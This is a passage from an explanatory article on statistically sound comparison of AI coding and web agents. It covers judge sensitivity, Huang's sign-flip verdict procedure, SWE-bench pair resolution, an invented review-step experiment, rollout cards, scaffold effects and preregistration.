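Researchers can also choose which result to report. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested whether replacing one LLM judge with another changed how eight models ranked on reasoning accuracy. The new judge scored the runs twice, and the paper gives the higher correlation for each type of website: 0.92 for Reddit, 0.68 for Wikipedia and 0.62 for shopping. Typical agreement may therefore be lower. By contrast, Patel and several colleagues at IBM, which developed the CODS benchmark, published evidence that their own ranking was fragile.

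Selection also favors reports of reversals, since a reversal makes a more interesting paper than an unchanged ranking. Even researchers who set out to study scoring rules found few clear reversals. Masters and colleagues re-graded public records from six benchmarks and reported a swap between leading models on only one.

*Messier* is less open to either kind of selection, because Krsteski and colleagues included every benchmark in their corpus that had several check results per task. But only three benchmarks qualified, and the published correlations compare just two rules. None of these studies can show how often a change of rule reverses a ranking. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose the rules before seeing any scores, apply them to every benchmark with suitable public runs, and report pairs of agents with similar scores separately from pairs whose scores are far apart.

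## How to compare two agent designs on a shared task

When two agents have similar scores, their order on a leaderboard doesn't show which is better, but the leaderboard's published results may. Huang's September 2026 paper sets out a procedure for checking, which ends with either a winner or the reason the results don't support one. Among the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified, the procedure found a stable winner in only 5 of 45 pairs.

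### Five steps and five verdicts

1. State the estimand. The evaluator writes down which agents the score describes, on what population of tasks, and who or what decides whether a run succeeded. The share of a benchmark's 500 tasks that an agent solves is one estimand. Its success rate when every software project counts equally is another.
2. Check coverage. Both agents need runs on every type of task in the target population.
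3. Compare label sources. If experts and an automatic grader have judged the same runs, the evaluator checks whether they pick the same winner, which they did not on AgentRewardBench.
4. Estimate the difference. The evaluator compares the agents task by task, weights the types of task to match the target, and calculates a 95% interval. An agent wins if the interval excludes zero and its lead is at least as large as a practical margin, the smallest difference worth acting on. Huang uses 2 points when users have no figure of their own.
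5. Reweight the tasks. The evaluator calculates how far the mix of tasks would have to change before the leader lost its lead.

For the last step, let dₓ be the leader's advantage on tasks of type x and πₓ the share of such tasks in the target. The overall lead is the sum of πₓ × dₓ. Huang's "sign-flip radius" is the smallest total change in the shares that brings this sum to zero, counting both increases and decreases. A radius of 0.25 means the lead disappears if 12.5% of the total weight moves from tasks that suit the leader to tasks that don't. If the leader is ahead on every type, no reweighting can remove its lead and the radius is infinite.

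The procedure reports the first of these verdicts that applies:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | An agent has no runs on part of the target population |
| Verifier-sensitive | Experts and the automatic grader pick different winners |
| Underpowered | The interval includes zero, or the lead is smaller than the margin |
| Target-sensitive | Reweighting to the target reverses the published order, or changes the lead by more than the margin, after allowing for chance |
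| Stable | None of the above |

"Underpowered" is a slightly misleading name, because it also covers a 1-point lead measured so precisely that more tasks wouldn't change the verdict. The margin is also fairly lenient, since it applies to the estimated lead rather than the bottom of the interval. An agent with an estimated lead of 2.5 points and an interval from 0.1 to 4.9 would win, even though its true lead could be negligible.

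Huang tested the procedure on simulated agents whose true success rates were known. In each of five situations, it gave the right verdict in at least 95.7% of 300 trials. The procedure can't detect a fault that affects all the labels, so an evaluator should check the benchmark first. Zhu and colleagues found that an empty agent passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. They recommend writing an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible. They also suggest investigating any agent that fails easy tasks or passes only hard ones.

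### Why unresolved pairs outnumber reversals

For SWE-bench Verified, Huang chose an estimand that gives the benchmark's 12 projects equal weight. Of the 45 pairs, 5 were stable, 1 was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered.

These verdicts treat each pair separately. With the stricter intervals that allow for all 45 comparisons, no pair had a winner. A company that chose two agents before seeing any results can use the ordinary intervals, but anyone who wants to name the best of the ten agents needs the stricter ones.

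Weighting projects equally causes part of the uncertainty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django, and only about 8% from the five smallest projects. With equal weighting, the roughly 40 tasks from those five determine 42% of the score. The 95% interval for a leading submission is then about 14 points wide, twice as wide as for the ordinary score.

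The reweighting changed the gap by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs. One submission moved ahead of another that had solved two more tasks, by 78.0% to 76.8%. With intervals this wide, such a change is weak evidence of a real difference. A company that maintains a Django website would also have little reason to weight all 12 projects equally.

Close pairs remain unresolved without any reweighting. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared each of the top 30 submissions with its neighbour in the ranking. If one agent alone solves b tasks and the other alone solves c, the difference is significant at the 5% level roughly when

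|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c).

The two agents in the median pair had different results on 61 tasks, so one would have needed a lead of about 15 tasks to pass the test. The median lead was one task, and none of the 29 pairs passed an exact version of the test. Leading agents also succeed and fail on largely the same tasks. Of the 500 tasks, 285 were solved by all of the top ten agents and 51 by none of them, so only the other 164 can separate any of these agents.

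Unresolved pairs outnumber reversals because a new scoring rule most easily reverses tiny leads, which could be due to chance. A pair counts as a reversal only if each agent clearly leads under one of the two rules. If the lead under either rule is unclear, the pair is unresolved.

Newer models' scores can also be too close to separate. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2% in September, all with the same scaffold. If each model attempted the 500 tasks once, they solved 485, 482 and 481. In the case most favorable to Opus 5, it solved every task that Sol solved and four more. If the two models were equally good, a 4-to-0 split in either direction would still have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. No pattern of results consistent with these scores could show a significant difference between any two of the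 three models.

Benchmarks with larger gaps between agents can support a ranking. On the full SWE-bench test set, with 2,294 tasks and submissions scoring from 0.2% to 52.6%, Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) separates 34 of 36 pairs of models with only about 160 tasks, after correcting for multiple comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs are unresolved in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test.

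### An invented comparison, from plan to conclusion

Suppose a company uses an agent to repair faults in its software. A developer adds a step in which a second call to the model reviews each repair before the agent submits it. The company expects more successes and higher costs. Before the main experiment, it writes a plan:

- The estimand is the difference in the share of tickets that the two versions repair in one attempt, using the same model and tools. The target workload is half routine tickets and half complex ones.
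- The comparison excludes tickets that change live databases, because the test system can't reproduce them.
- Hidden tests decide whether a repair succeeds, and crashes count as failures. Engineers will also review a sample of repairs without knowing which version wrote them.
- The practical margin is 4 points. In a small pilot, the review step cost an extra 40 cents per ticket. The company values a successful repair at $10, so the step has to produce at least four more repairs per 100 tickets to pay for itself.

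Both versions then attempt the same 600 tickets.

| Result | Routine tickets | Complex tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions succeed | 300 | 70 |
| Only the version with review succeeds | 28 | 38 |
| Only the original succeeds | 20 | 14 |
| Neither succeeds | 52 | 78 |
| Total | 400 | 200 |
| Gain from review | +2 points | +12 points |

The overall gain in the test is 32 tickets out of 600, or 5.3 percentage points. But two-thirds of the test tickets are routine, compared with half in the target workload. Weighting the two types equally raises the estimated gain to 7 percentage points.

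For n tickets of one type, let b and c again be the numbers that only one version repairs, and let d = (b − c) ÷ n be the gain. The variance of d is approximately

[(b + c) ÷ n − d²] ÷ n.

This gives variances of about 0.0003 for routine tickets and 0.0012 for complex ones. Each type has a weight of one-half, so the variance of the overall gain is a quarter of their sum, and the standard error is about 2 points. The 95% interval runs from 3.2 to 10.8 points. If the company ignored that both versions attempted the same tickets, the interval would be wider, from 1.4 to 12.6 points.

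The engineers review both repairs for 100 tickets and accept 53 from the version with review and 47 from the original, which weakly confirms the test result. The review step helps on both types of ticket, so changing the mix would not reverse the result. If a share w of tickets is complex, the gain is 2 + 10w points, which falls below the 4-point margin when fewer than 20% are complex.

This result would count as stable under Huang's procedure. The company can conclude that, for an even mix of these tickets and with this model, review raises the success rate by about 7 points. It also raises the average cost from $0.60 to $1.00 per ticket, as the pilot suggested. At $10 per repair, the extra successes are worth about $0.70 per ticket, but the interval runs from $0.32 to $1.08. The company can be confident that review raises the success rate, but somewhat less confident that it is worth the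 extra $0.40 per ticket.

The company can't conclude that review would help another model or help with database changes. The experiment also doesn't show that review is the best use of the extra 40 cents. To test that, the company would need a third version that spends the same amount on repeated attempts.

### Rollout cards

Readers can check a conclusion like this only if the company publishes more than the final percentages. Masters and colleagues propose a format for this, called a rollout card. It records every run, including the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, the files it produced, the timing and any failures. It also lists each scoring rule the evaluator applied, with the code or version where possible.

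For each rule, the card includes a "drops manifest", which lists what the rule used and left out. In the invented example, the manifest would show that the success score uses only the final code, excludes no runs, and leaves out cost and time. If a company has to withhold private data, the card can record which fields are missing and why.

Such records let other researchers compare agents in ways the original evaluators didn't consider. Masters and colleagues examined saved runs of Tree-of-Thought, a design that explores several partial solutions, on 20 crossword puzzles. They compared a version that abandoned unpromising solutions early with one that didn't. The version that abandoned them had a higher average reward (0.44 against 0.32) and tried far fewer distinct actions (28.65 against 48.65). In five puzzles the two versions earned the same reward but searched very differently, which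 a comparison of rewards alone would have missed.

Masters and colleagues acknowledge that cards don't prevent selective reporting or a selective choice of metric. A company could test its agent on five benchmarks and publish a complete card only for the one where it scored best. Saved runs even make it easier to search for a flattering metric, because trying another rule requires no new runs. But a card does let a sceptical reader apply other rules to the published runs.

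### Should every model use the same scaffold?

In early versions of their position paper *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) called for a single framework with fixed prompts, memory, tools and test environments. In the current version, they argue that agent performance is not a single target.

The early argument was that a model is only one part of an agent, as an engine is one part of a racing car, so testers comparing models should keep the rest of the agent the same. Otherwise, they can mistake faults elsewhere for faults in the model. For example, a prompt that works through OpenAI's service may fail on Microsoft's because of a content filter, and the benchmark may record this as the agent's failure.

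Scaffolds affect scores enough to be a serious concern when comparing agents. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Among public submissions, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, while the top 30 submissions spanned only 8.8 points. The scaffolds' basic designs don't explain all of that variation, since scores typically differed by about 5 points when teams later resubmitted the same named scaffold and model.

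The case against a single framework is that a scaffold can suit one model better than another. Liu and colleagues found that two scaffolds ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, a swing of 15.1 points. This evidence comes from submissions by different teams, which may have put more work into some combinations than others. But Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also reversed order on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold changed. Even a standard way of sending requests may favor some models. Epoch AI cites a figure from the Chinese developer MiniMax, whose model's tau-bench score differed by 23 points between the company's own interface and the usual one.

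The current version's position fits this evidence better. Testing models in a common scaffold can't show which is best in general if the ranking depends on the scaffold. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to measure the most that AI can do. As Huang points out, someone who wants to attribute a result to the model alone needs to test several models in several scaffolds. For a company buying a finished agent, the relevant comparison is between complete products, each with its own scaffold.

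A standard scaffold also has to change as models improve. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly. Its graph now shows only the newer results by default. An early proposal by Zhu, Sun and colleagues would handle such changes by numbering each version of the framework and comparing scores only within a version.

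### Choosing the main metric in advance

Under the same proposal, evaluators would report accuracy, number of steps, tokens and response time separately. This tells readers more, but it also gives a developer four chances to find a favourable result. If two agents are equally good and an evaluator compares them on ten independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is usually lower for real metrics, because they tend to rise and fall together.

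One remedy is preregistration, or publishing the plan before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that fixes the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision threshold and how to handle unusable responses. If an LLM judge will grade the results, the plan also specifies the judge's version and prompt. Researchers can still report other metrics, but they label anything they didn't plan as exploratory.

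To show how much freedom researchers have without such a plan, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the bias and presented their agreement as evidence that the result was robust. Vaccaro notes that ordinary benchmarks leave less room for choice than this psychological experiment did, because their tasks and metrics are fixed. But an evaluator comparing agents still has to choose a scaffold, a budget and a way to count failed runs.

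Critics object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can try many versions and report one. A harder objection is that a researcher can run all the trials first and then register the version that worked. The template includes a history of pilot tests, but a dishonest researcher can leave some out.

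*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a stronger safeguard. The researcher registers an experiment to run on a model that doesn't exist yet, with precise rules for which future release will count. Nobody can tune a prompt to a model before its release, and prompts tuned to produce a desired result on one model often fail on another. But if a scaffold's gain disappears on the new model, the result is hard to interpret. The original gain may have come from selective reporting, or the scaffold may have helped only the older model. Running the registered comparison on fresh tasks with the older model as well would help distinguish these explanations.
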